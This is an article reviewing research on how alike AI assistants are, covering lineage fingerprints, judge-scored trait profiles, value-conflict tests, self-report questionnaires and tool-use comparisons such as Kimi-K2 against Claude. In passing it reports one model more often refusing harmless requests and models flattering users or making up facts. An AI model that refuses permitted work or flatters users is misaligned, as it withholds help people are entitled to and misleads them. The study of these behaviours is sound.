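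A model can also bear little resemblance to the one it descends from. Bruckner found that one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to models from the Qwen family than to any Llama, and attributes this to heavy post-training overwriting the original habits. Across the whole collection, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, which Parikh later also found to be nearest neighbours, were 0.141 apart in Bruckner's data. This is almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers, which makes a common origin more plausible.

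Methods that identify a model's version may not work for tracing its descent. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 derived models, LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only five. Several newer methods are designed to trace descent. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each question slightly and compares how two models' answers change. *STEMMA* examines the boundaries between regions of input where a model gives different answers, since descendants often inherit these boundaries. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for several parents and returns a set of models that contains all the true parents with a probability fixed in advance.

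Reported error rates deserve some caution if a method was tested on the same models used to develop it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in a prompt. The fingerprint made no errors during development. On new pairs of models, it could be applied only half the time, and in those cases it detected only half of the related pairs.

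Someone who has a model's files can examine its internal activity. *TokenPrint* (2026) records which tokens a model's intermediate layers favour after each prompt in a set. REEF, as *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes it, feeds the same inputs to two models and compares the activity in their hidden layers. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), such fingerprints must still match a model's descendants after fine-tuning or compression, but must not match an unrelated model, even one with the same network design.

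### Why a good fingerprint is a poor measure of character

These requirements make a fingerprint reliable but a poor guide to character. If every assistant gave the same honest answer to a question, that would be an important resemblance, but the tester would drop the question because it wouldn't help identify them. The tester also prefers answers that don't change with the system prompt, even though a system prompt can change much of an assistant's manner. The traits that remain may be as trivial as a preference for the number 47. Parikh had a program choose the most informative questions separately on each half of the data. Four questions were among its first ten choices both times, and they asked for a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile.

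Two assistants can therefore match even if they behave quite differently. In Parikh's test with the "Ava" system prompt, 31 questions asked four times each still identified the model 91 percent of the time. A company could presumably build a chatty shopping assistant and a terse legal one on the same model, and both would have much the same fingerprint. Fine-tuning can also change what a model states as fact or tends to favour without hiding its parent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, among other things, and found the new habit by comparing the model's token probabilities with those of its base model. That comparison brings out what fine-tuning changed, whereas a test for descent looks for what stayed the same.

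Fingerprints give some information about the rest of a model's behavior. Yax and colleagues predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on standard tests from each model's position among other models. These scores measure ability, however, and two equally able assistants can differ in manner and values.

A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. When reasoning is switched off, Parikh's method attributes the one-word answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to the earlier Kimi K2, so a change of setting can look like a change of model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services advertised as running the same model, and ten of those pairs were farther apart than the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. Some of these services may have been running a different model, but the cause could also be differences in software or numerical precision that a user might not notice.

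Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, after which a classifier could barely tell the two models' prose apart. This is perhaps the clearest case of models that write alike but come from different base models. A successful test of a model's origin would still have to distinguish them.

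## How are the personality traits and values of assistants compared?

People who find two assistants alike usually mean that they share traits such as being polite, long-winded or quick to flatter, rather than the kind of quirk a fingerprint may rest on, such as a preference for the number 47. Simple counts cannot measure these traits, so researchers ask another language model to judge them, set up situations in which the assistant has to choose, or ask the assistant about itself. Each method produces a trait profile, a list with one score per trait. Different methods can give the same model quite different profiles.

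### Judging answers in pairs

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a software tool that compares models on 40 traits. Some concern format, such as bold type, and others concern tone, flattery, safety or reasoning. A later version of the paper, which includes models from 2026, tests ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers is better. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with one from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model used as the reference, and decides which shows more of each trait. For an item such as "is more polite", the judge can choose either answer, both or neither.

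The resulting score, called strength, is the judge's agreement with the rule "always pick this model", corrected for chance and multiplied by the share of pairs in which the judge picked one side. Since chance agreement is one half here, this simplifies to

strength = (W − L) / N

where W is the number of pairs in which the judge picked the model's answer, L the number in which it picked GPT-4o's, and N the number of all pairs. Suppose that the judge finds the model's answer more polite in 200 of 500 pairs, GPT-4o's in 100, and picks neither side in the remaining 200. The strength is then 0.2. A score near zero can mean that the model is about as polite as GPT-4o, or that politeness rarely came up.

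The developers' models hardly differ on some traits, such as including ethical considerations, where all ten scored between −0.06 and 0.11. They have become more alike on others, such as complimenting users on their questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored within 0.03 of zero. Formatting still varies widely, even within a family. GPT-5-Chat's score for bold and italic text (0.69) was much closer to Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.71) than to that of its own successor, GPT-5.1-Chat (−0.50). Across all 40 traits, the largest gap between two versions averaged 0.26 for the ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini.

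Two versions of a model can differ in style even when they share a name and release date. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found that the experimental version was more verbose (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95) in nearly every pair of responses.

### How much depends on the judge

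To test the Gemini judge, Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 assess the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's politeness score fell from 0.47 to −0.22, which means that the Gemini judge rated it clearly more polite than GPT-4o while Claude rated it less polite. GPT-5.1-Chat's score for casual language rose from 0.03 to 0.63. An earlier version of the paper featured casual language in its main chart, but Findeis and colleagues replaced it with a trait on which the judges' scores agreed more closely.

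Each judge slightly favours models from its own family. Relative to the GPT models, switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' scores by 0.025 on average and raised the Claude models' scores by 0.016. But favouritism can't explain most of the change in politeness, because the Claude judge gave all ten models, including the four Claude models, lower politeness scores than the Gemini judge did. The two judges seem to apply the word "polite" differently.

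People also have trouble judging these traits. Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 pairs of answers for ten traits without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed on whether politeness was relevant to a pair only slightly more often than chance would predict. When the labellers and the Gemini judge both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same answer 88 percent of the time on average, but only 64 percent for factual correctness. This check is modest because it involved only two people, both with a stake in the result.

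The judges agree much better on traits that are easy to see in the text. For example, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro scores of 0.74 and 0.75 for verbosity, and both gave it 0.71 for bold and italic text. They also agree better on how models rank than on the size of the scores. For the typical trait, the two judges' rankings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.83, compared with about 0.93 for repeated samples from a single judge's verdicts. Changing the judge typically shifted the gap between two families on a single trait by about 0.1, and by as much as 0.54. Findeis and colleagues therefore advise confirming such a gap with a judge from another family.

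Models also disagree when they score text for qualities other than personality. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had inexpensive models from seven developers score executives' answers in 1,946 conference calls with financial analysts. Across thirteen measures, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the answers were and 0.32 for integrity. More explicit instructions did not improve agreement. When the models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words, the correlation was only 0.23.

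Boustanifar and Mansouri also split the variation in scores into three nearly equal parts: differences between calls that the models agreed on, some models' tendency to give higher scores than others, and particular models scoring particular calls unusually high or low. Using one judge for every assistant removes the second source of variation from a comparison, but not the third. Averaging over all seven judges gave reliable rankings for ten of the thirteen measures, but reliable score levels for only five. A panel of judges is therefore better at showing which of two assistants is more polite than how much more polite it is.

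### Letting the model choose a trait

Judging which traits an answer shows is easier when the judge knows which ones to look for. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) name two traits in the system prompt, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tell the model to adopt whichever it would most like to and keep to it without announcing the choice. The model then answers an ordinary user's message, and a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, decides which of the two traits the answer shows. They call the result a revealed preference because it comes from what the model does, not what it reports about itself.

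The list has 144 one-word traits, which form 10,296 possible pairs. With 25,000 answers, each pair comes up only two or three times, but each trait takes part in about 350 comparisons. Maiya and colleagues turn these into a ranking with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players who have not all met. If two traits have scores R₁ and R₂, the expected probability that the model chooses the first is

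1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so that a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76 percent chance.

Maiya and colleagues tested three small open models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B more often chose "colloquial". Google's Gemma 3 4B preferred "excitable" and "enthusiastic", and its top-ranked trait was "anxious". To compare whole profiles, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

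ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a trait's ranks in the two models and n is the number of traits. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.44 over the three pairs of models. With 144 traits, that means a trait's rank typically differs by about 44 places between two models, compared with 59 for unrelated rankings.

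After Maiya and colleagues trained all three models towards the same gentle, loving character, the correlation rose to 0.87, or about 21 places. The test detected this deliberate resemblance, which is good evidence that it measures something real. The size of the increase is less certain, because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the example answers used in training and may be especially good at recognizing traits expressed in its own style.

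The test measures how a model behaves when invited to choose a trait, which may differ from how it behaves by default. A model might pick "poetic" over "blunt" every time and still never write poetically when a user asks about tax forms. The published results also provide no direct evidence about Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because the three models tested were far smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

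### Forcing a choice between values

A model can usually favor one manner over another without sacrificing anything, but when two values conflict, its answer has to give up some of one value to serve the other. Developers publish documents (model specifications or constitutions) that describe how their assistants should behave. These documents list many good principles but cannot settle every conflict between them.

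In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that bring two legitimate values into conflict. For example, a user may want advice on charging different prices in regions with different incomes, which sets business effectiveness against social equity. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers had each answer rated from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and measured how much the ratings varied between models.

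In the more than 70,000 cases where the models diverged substantially, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, OpenAI's models favoured efficiency, and Gemini placed more weight on emotional depth. Grok 4 stood out for being more willing to answer requests that other models treated as harmful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for more often refusing requests that the others treated as harmless.

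Such differences are closer to what people mean by character than frequent use of bold type is, but they are not necessarily the developers' deliberate choices. Zhang and colleagues found that strong disagreement between models was a sign of contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, so a model's choice may show only how its training happened to fill a gap. A set of conflicts picked because models disagree about them will make assistants look less alike than they are in everyday use. A fingerprinting test has the same effect when it drops the questions that every model answers the same way.

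### Asking the model about itself

The easiest method is to give a model a personality questionnaire written for people. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the results match what models tend to write. The study used eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS series and four standard questionnaires, two about values and two about the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. A typical item is "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature", which the model rates from 1 to 5.

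For comparison, Song and colleagues used an existing collection of 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible answers. One request, for example, is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Researchers had already linked many of the answers to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely each answer matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to each answer. A model scores high on agreeableness if it assigns high probability to the answers that agreeable people identify with.

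The two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, as did the two about personality, at 0.77. But questionnaire results correlated only weakly with answer probabilities, at about 0.3 for values and 0.26 or 0.11 for personality, depending on the questionnaire. For the larger Gemma model, the personality ranking from one questionnaire was nearly the reverse of the ranking from answer probabilities, with a correlation of −0.80.

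Song and colleagues attribute much of the questionnaires' apparent consistency to the wording of the items. The word "forgiving" makes it obvious that the item is about agreeableness, so a model can give whatever answer it has learned is desirable in an assistant. When asked which trait or value an item measured, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on average for the questionnaires, but 0.09 for the realistic requests and answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

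To test this explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking when others have nothing left to say. In the longer personality questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in the models' ratings before the rewrite and 24 percent after it, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53 to 43 percent, and might have been due to chance. Obvious wording therefore explains a good part of the consistency, but probably not all of it.

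Post-training seems to add to the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the share of variation explained by the value an item targets rose from 42 to 61 percent with tuning when the target was more obvious. For the less obvious items, the share stayed at about 45 percent. Post-training apparently teaches a model how an assistant should describe itself, and this affects its answers most when a question's target is obvious.

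The answer probabilities may be the faulty measure, because they cover answers that someone else wrote and that the model might never produce. Song and colleagues also found no sign that a model consistently favours answers linked to the same value, which could mean that the models lack stable values or that the measure is too noisy to detect them. Even when people rated the same answers, the value linked to each answer explained only about 8 percent of the variation in ratings, though this was well above chance. But people's questionnaire results did predict which answers they identified with, so the two methods can agree in principle. The safest reading is that we can't tell from a questionnaire how a model will answer users, and that we still lack a fully satisfactory replacement.

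Assistants from different developers may resemble each other more in how they describe themselves than in how they behave. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 scales, such as "cruel" to "kind". They then placed each model in a six-dimensional space derived from people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI described themselves in broadly similar terms, as heroic, angelic, traditional and geeky. The characters they matched most closely included Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the all-knowing helper in *The Good Place*. Open models gave noisier and sometimes contradictory descriptions.

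Prama and colleagues question whether these self-descriptions are accurate. They point out that models that describe themselves as precise also make up facts, and that a model's claimed kindness may be a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also found that developers' documents repeatedly emphasize knowledge, competence and obedience. Several companies may therefore have trained their assistants to describe a good assistant in much the same way, whether or not the assistants behave that way.

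Models also differ in which description of their own identity they prefer. In experiments from 2026, thirteen models from six developers rated six descriptions of what they are: the current conversation, the trained weights, all copies running at once, the whole model family, the character, or the model together with its tools and memory. When the system prompt gave little more than the model's name, eleven of the thirteen rated the character highest. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.83, but those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correlated with the others at only about 0.35 and were unusually high for the current conversation. These preferences are easy to override, since models given one of the six descriptions in their system prompt made it their first choice 75 to 96 percent of the time. As with the questionnaires, agreement between models may partly reflect similar training in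 how to talk about themselves.

### From a trait profile to a distance

Once two models have scores for the same traits, it is easy to calculate how far apart they are. If aₜ and bₜ are the scores of models A and B for trait t, and wₜ is the weight given to that trait, a common choice is

d(A, B) = √( Σ wₜ (aₜ − bₜ)² )

The result looks objective, but it depends on decisions made before the calculation. The scores from Findeis and colleagues can illustrate this. In each cell, the first number comes from the Gemini judge and the second from the Claude judge:

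| Trait, relative to GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Chat | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | −0.58 / −0.68 | 0.09 / −0.01 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Uses more bold and italics | −0.43 / −0.54 | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.25 | −0.10 / −0.08 |
| More actively engages with the user | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 0.39 |

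Whether Claude is more like GPT or Gemini depends on which traits we compare and how we weight them. With all four traits, equal weights and the Gemini judge, Claude is closer to Gemini (a distance of 0.73) than to GPT (1.02). If we use only the last two traits, Claude is much closer to GPT (0.08) than to Gemini (0.41). Claude is also closer to GPT if we keep all four traits but give each of the last two more than about 4.2 times the weight of each of the first two.

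Weighting all traits equally also skews the comparison. The full list of 40 traits contains both "is more verbose" and "is more concise", so a difference in length counts roughly twice. It also contains traits that almost never appear in ordinary answers, such as reinforcing the user's anger, on which all ten models scored within 0.01 of zero. If we average the differences over all traits instead of adding them up, each of these traits makes the models look more alike. Maiya and colleagues avoid one of these problems by comparing ranks, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how strong the preferences are, and it also depends on which traits are listed.

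Using GPT-4o as the reference model also distorts the comparison, because strength records how often an assistant's answers show more of a trait than GPT-4o's, but not how much more. If one assistant always wrote slightly more than GPT-4o and another always wrote five times as much, both could score 1 for verbosity, and the distance between them on that trait would be zero.

Changing the judge can also reverse the result. With all four traits, both judges place Claude closer to Gemini than to GPT, mainly because they agree about length and formatting. But on engagement with the user alone, the Gemini judge scores Claude at 0.27, GPT at 0.24 and Gemini at 0.03, which places Claude closer to GPT. The Claude judge scores the same answers at 0.42 for Claude, 0.39 for Gemini and 0.32 for GPT, which places Claude closer to Gemini. The Claude judge's differences of 0.03 and 0.10 are small enough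 that interpreting them also requires knowing how much the scores vary when the same model answers again.

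## Do assistants behave alike when they use tools?

Assistants increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task in several steps by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or cancel a flight. These calls are recorded, so researchers can check which tools a model used without relying on the kind of judgment needed to decide whether an answer is polite, which depends partly on the judge. In a paper published in April 2026, Yang and colleagues compared other models' tool calls with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 resembled Sonnet 4.5 about as closely as another Claude model did, and the researchers suspect that Kimi-K2 inherited these habits from Claude.

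The tasks come from two sets of tests that imitate customer service at an airline, an online shop and a telephone company. As *τ-bench* (2024) explains, a language model plays the customer, and the model under test must help the customer while following a written company policy. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the designers of the airline and shop tasks wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is correct. Two models that succeed will therefore share many steps, such as the cancellation call in the earlier flight example.

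### Counting only the optional steps

To set these common steps aside, Yang and colleagues look at which tools the successful models used for each task. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ are the sets of tools that these models used, then

mandatory tools = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ

optional tools = (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ) − mandatory tools

A tool is mandatory if every successful model used it and optional if only some did. Two models agree on an optional tool if both used it or neither did.

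In one task, a customer wants to exchange an item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 both begin by looking the customer up by email address. GPT-5 skips this step and looks the customer up by name and zip code. All three complete the exchange, so the email look-up is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues see it as a habit that Claude and Kimi-K2 share.

Leaving out mandatory tools can greatly change the measured agreement between assistants. When Yang and colleagues counted all tools, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.5 percent of them, compared with 87.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. When they counted only optional tools, Gemini's agreement fell to 66.7 percent, while Opus's stayed the same.

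The definition is weak because it is based on what successful models did, not on what the task required. A shop assistant has to identify the customer. If some models do it by email and others by name, both look-ups count as optional, even though every model needs one of them. The customer can also influence the choice. In a sample exchange published by Sierra Research, which maintains the original test, the simulated customer has no email address to give and offers a name and zip code instead.

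Two models also score higher when neither uses a tool. Suppose the optional tools for a task are a reservation look-up, a customer look-up, a calculator and a list of airports. Models A and B both look up the reservation, only one looks up the customer, and neither uses the other two tools, so they agree on three out of four. If the only model that ever listed the airports had been left out of the study, that tool would drop off the list and the agreement would be two out of three. Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of models matters by repeatedly removing two at random. The ranking was stable, but average agreement with Claude fell for all eight models they checked, by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. The score therefore depends partly on how many other models were in the study.

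### The two similarity scores

Tool choice is one of three parts of Yang and colleagues' Action Graph Similarity (AGS). They draw each record as a graph in which every tool call is a point. Some arrows link a call to the next one, and others link a call to a later one that uses its result.

The second part of AGS, sequence, uses three rates: how often a model checks the data right after changing it, how often it looks something up right before a change, and how often it repeats a call that produced an error. The third part, reuse of results, uses three numbers: the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls. For each of these two parts, Yang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the models' three numbers on every task, then average over tasks. AGS is the unweighted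 average of the three parts.

Cosine similarity is an odd choice for the third part because it depends only on the ratios between the numbers, not their size. Suppose one model uses earlier results in 40 percent of its calls, with a longest chain of two, and another does so in 80 percent, with a longest chain of four. If neither uses a result twice, the numbers are (0.4, 2, 0) and (0.8, 4, 0), and the similarity is exactly 1. Chain length also tends to outweigh the two shares, which can't exceed 1. High scores on this part are therefore easy to get, and 15 of the 18 entries in the study scored above 85 percent.

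The other score, Response Pattern Similarity (RPS), compares what the models write. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first sorts each model's messages and reasoning into five stages: identifying the customer, asking for missing details, carrying out the request, asking for confirmation and reporting the result. It then compares the two models stage by stage and rates their similarity from 1 (completely different) to 5 (very similar), considering wording, structure and whether each model does what it just said it would. RPS is the average overall rating.

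### How close Kimi-K2 comes to Claude

Yang and colleagues ran 50 tasks from each of the three businesses. They compared 18 entries from eight developers, counting some models more than once at different reasoning settings, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. These are some of the results, with AGS and its parts in percent:

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Tool choice | Sequence | Reuse of results | AGS | RPS |
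|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 84.3 | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6 | 70.8 | 94.7 | 82.7 | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 3.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 3.05 |
| Kimi-K2 (no thinking) | 70.2 | 73.3 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 | 2.70 |
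| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.5 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 2.87 |

Kimi-K2 (thinking) has the highest AGS and RPS of any model from outside Anthropic. Its AGS is 0.3 points below that of Claude Opus 4.1, but it scores higher on tool choice and reuse of results. Claude and Kimi-K2 also use similar wording in the records, where both respond to progress with "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", while GPT-5 is brief and procedural.

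The lead over Opus on tool choice looks less impressive when compared with the first row of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off agrees with its own thinking mode on 79.1 percent of optional tools, and both Kimi-K2 (thinking) and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 agree with that mode more often. A high score on tool choice therefore can't be a reliable sign of common origin, because another model can match Claude's choices better than Claude does at a different setting. Kimi-K2 without thinking is also slightly further from Claude on tool choice than GPT-5 is.

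Yang and colleagues also compared the three main models on tasks grouped by outcome. When both models in a pair succeeded, Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on 66.1 percent of optional tools, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-5 and Claude. When both failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (38.7 percent) than with Claude (35.5 percent), although Yang and colleagues describe its closer agreement with Claude as stable across outcomes.

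### Training a student on Claude's records

To check whether AGS can detect copying when it has actually happened, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing shop and airline tasks. They measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training, before and after:

| Change after fine-tuning | Toward Claude (teacher) | Toward DeepSeek-R1 (control) |
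|---|---|---|
| AGS | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Tool choice | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Sequence | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Reuse of results | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Ordinary graph similarity | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| RPS (scale of 1 to 5) | +1.36 | +0.81 |

Ordinary graph similarity depends on how many points and arrows one would have to add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other. It rose almost as much toward DeepSeek-R1 as toward Claude, so it could not have shown which was the teacher. This is probably because it counts every call. As a weak model learns to do the tasks properly, it makes more of the calls that any competent model makes, so it becomes more like all of them. AGS passed the check because it rose only toward the teacher.

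Two thirds of the rise in AGS toward Claude came from the part that measures reuse of results, but that part rose toward the control as well. Tool choice, the study's main idea, hardly moved toward Claude and mostly moved away from DeepSeek-R1. After training, the student's AGS with Claude was 0.72, which would put it near the bottom of the 18 entries in the main comparison. The one model known to have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore resembled it less than most models did. A small model trained on 200 examples may have had too little to learn from, but the result shows that we can't tell from the level of AGS whether a model learned from Claude. At best, we could tell from a change in AGS, but nobody outside Moonshot can measure Kimi-K2 before and after any such training.

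### Does the resemblance point to copying?

Yang and colleagues argue that a model from another developer has probably inherited something from Claude if it scores as high as other Claude models do. They support this with three pairs of models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had an AGS of 87.2 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 86.7 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet 4.5, which come from different developers, had 81.1 percent, 5.9 points below the average of the other two pairs.

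Three pairs are too few to show what is normal within or between families. The scores also vary. Opus and Sonnet scored 83.0 percent on the full set of tasks. On what Yang and colleagues describe as the same subset of 50 tasks, they scored 87.2 percent in one analysis and 82.1 in another, a difference nearly as large as the gap between families. Kimi-K2's AGS ranged from 80.9 to 86.2 percent when the temperature changed, so its 0.3-point distance from Opus means little.

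A further check used GPT-5 as the reference instead of Claude. If Kimi-K2 were a typical model, it might be equally close to both. Its AGS was 76.1 percent with GPT-5 and 81.9 percent with Claude, which Yang and colleagues take as confirmation that it inherited its behavior from Claude. But all eight models in this check were closer to Claude than to GPT-5. The difference was 5.8 points for Kimi-K2 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-R1, which came out months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the six models other than Kimi-K2 (thinking) and Opus, the difference averaged 3.6 points. Most of Kimi-K2's difference may therefore reflect GPT-5's unusual way of working, with only about two points particular to Kimi-K2.

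The RPS judge may well find more similarity than a neutral one would, because its instructions describe it as an expert in detecting distillation and call a shared anomaly the strongest sign of it. When Yang and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, rate 50 of the same comparisons between Claude and Kimi-K2, the two judges gave the same rating 46 percent of the time and were within one point 94 percent of the time. RPS scores also partly reflect shared competence, which AGS tries to exclude. In a telephone-company task, GPT-5 told the customer to use tools that only the assistant had, while Claude and Kimi-K2 correctly explained what to do on the phone. GPT-5 scored 1.50 for similarity to Claude and Kimi-K2 scored about 3.75, although two assistants that avoid the same mistake need not have anything else in common.

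The shared habits could also come from convergence. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and *MUA-RL* describes one such method for conversations with users. Penalizing an assistant for changing the wrong order could teach it to double-check, whichever developer trained it. The software around the model can also make assistants behave more alike. In a small test with 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved Claude and GPT-5 from a plain setup to OpenHands, a framework whose instructions encourage combining actions and using efficient tools. Agreement on optional tools rose from 21 to 76 percent. They used the plain setup in the main study for this reason, but a developer could train similar instructions into a model.

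The study gives fairly good evidence that Kimi-K2 (thinking) handled these customer-service tasks more like Claude than most models did, in words as well as actions. Its evidence that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's outputs is much weaker. The tasks were all in English and covered only three lines of business, so the resemblance may not extend to other work.

### Action patterns in coding agents

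The main comparison doesn't compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) with a second run of itself, so it lacks a null baseline. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, built one for agents that repair software. They used a program to translate the different tools and commands in 143,209 records into common actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing. For each task, they randomly split four runs of the same agent into two halves and compared the halves on six measures, including the number of actions and the number of test runs. The halves differed significantly on three or more measures only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 58 of 60 pairs of different agents that solved almost equally many tasks. This shows that the differences are real, though with enough runs even a small difference becomes significant.

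Their results also show that reasoning effort can greatly change a model's habits. With the same software, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after the last edit in 12.7 percent of runs at the lowest effort setting and 66.8 percent at the highest. Yang and colleagues count this kind of optional check as a model's own preference.

Researchers can also design tasks that bring out optional behavior, instead of looking for it in ordinary work. For *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In the first task, the initial test run either works or fails with a temporary error, and the model can retry immediately or investigate. In the second, an old test may contradict the user's instructions. The third shows whether a model checks its work without being told to. Given six runs, one per version, a classifier picked the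 right model out of 24 between 91 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the harness (the software that passes the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls). Leaving out the task with the contradictory test reduced accuracy the most.

In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten coding agents by the sequences of actions they tend to repeat. The method starts with single actions and repeatedly merges those that often occur together, much as tokenizers build tokens from letters. It then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' use of the resulting patterns, as Bruckner did for one-word answers. A classifier based on these patterns identified the right agent 85.7 percent of the time, versus 11.1 percent for guessing.

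One of the ten was a Qwen model that its developers had openly trained on the records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its divergence from this teacher was 0.25, about half the 0.518 between different generations within a model family. The two also shared the same most distinctive habit, creating a file and then immediately running a test. Here a known student did stand out as similar to its teacher, but this is a single pair and both ran in the same harness. The shared harness matters because the same model in two different harnesses had a divergence of 0.533, more than twice that of the student and teacher.

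## How similar are the answers of different developers' assistants?

A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" places hardly any limits on the answer. Several studies have found that assistants from different developers still answer such requests similarly, but how similar the answers seem depends heavily on what the researchers use for comparison.

### Metaphors about time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 requests from a set of 26,070 open-ended ones that people had sent to GPT-4. They put each request to more than 70 models, fifty times per model, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, one model's fifty answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 among the 25 models reported in detail. DeepSeek-V3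 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models were at the top of this range. Some answers shared exact phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two models also wrote identical mottos, but both were Qwen models, so this isn't evidence of similarity between developers.

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues took 1,250 metaphors about time written by 25 models, reduced the metaphors' embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

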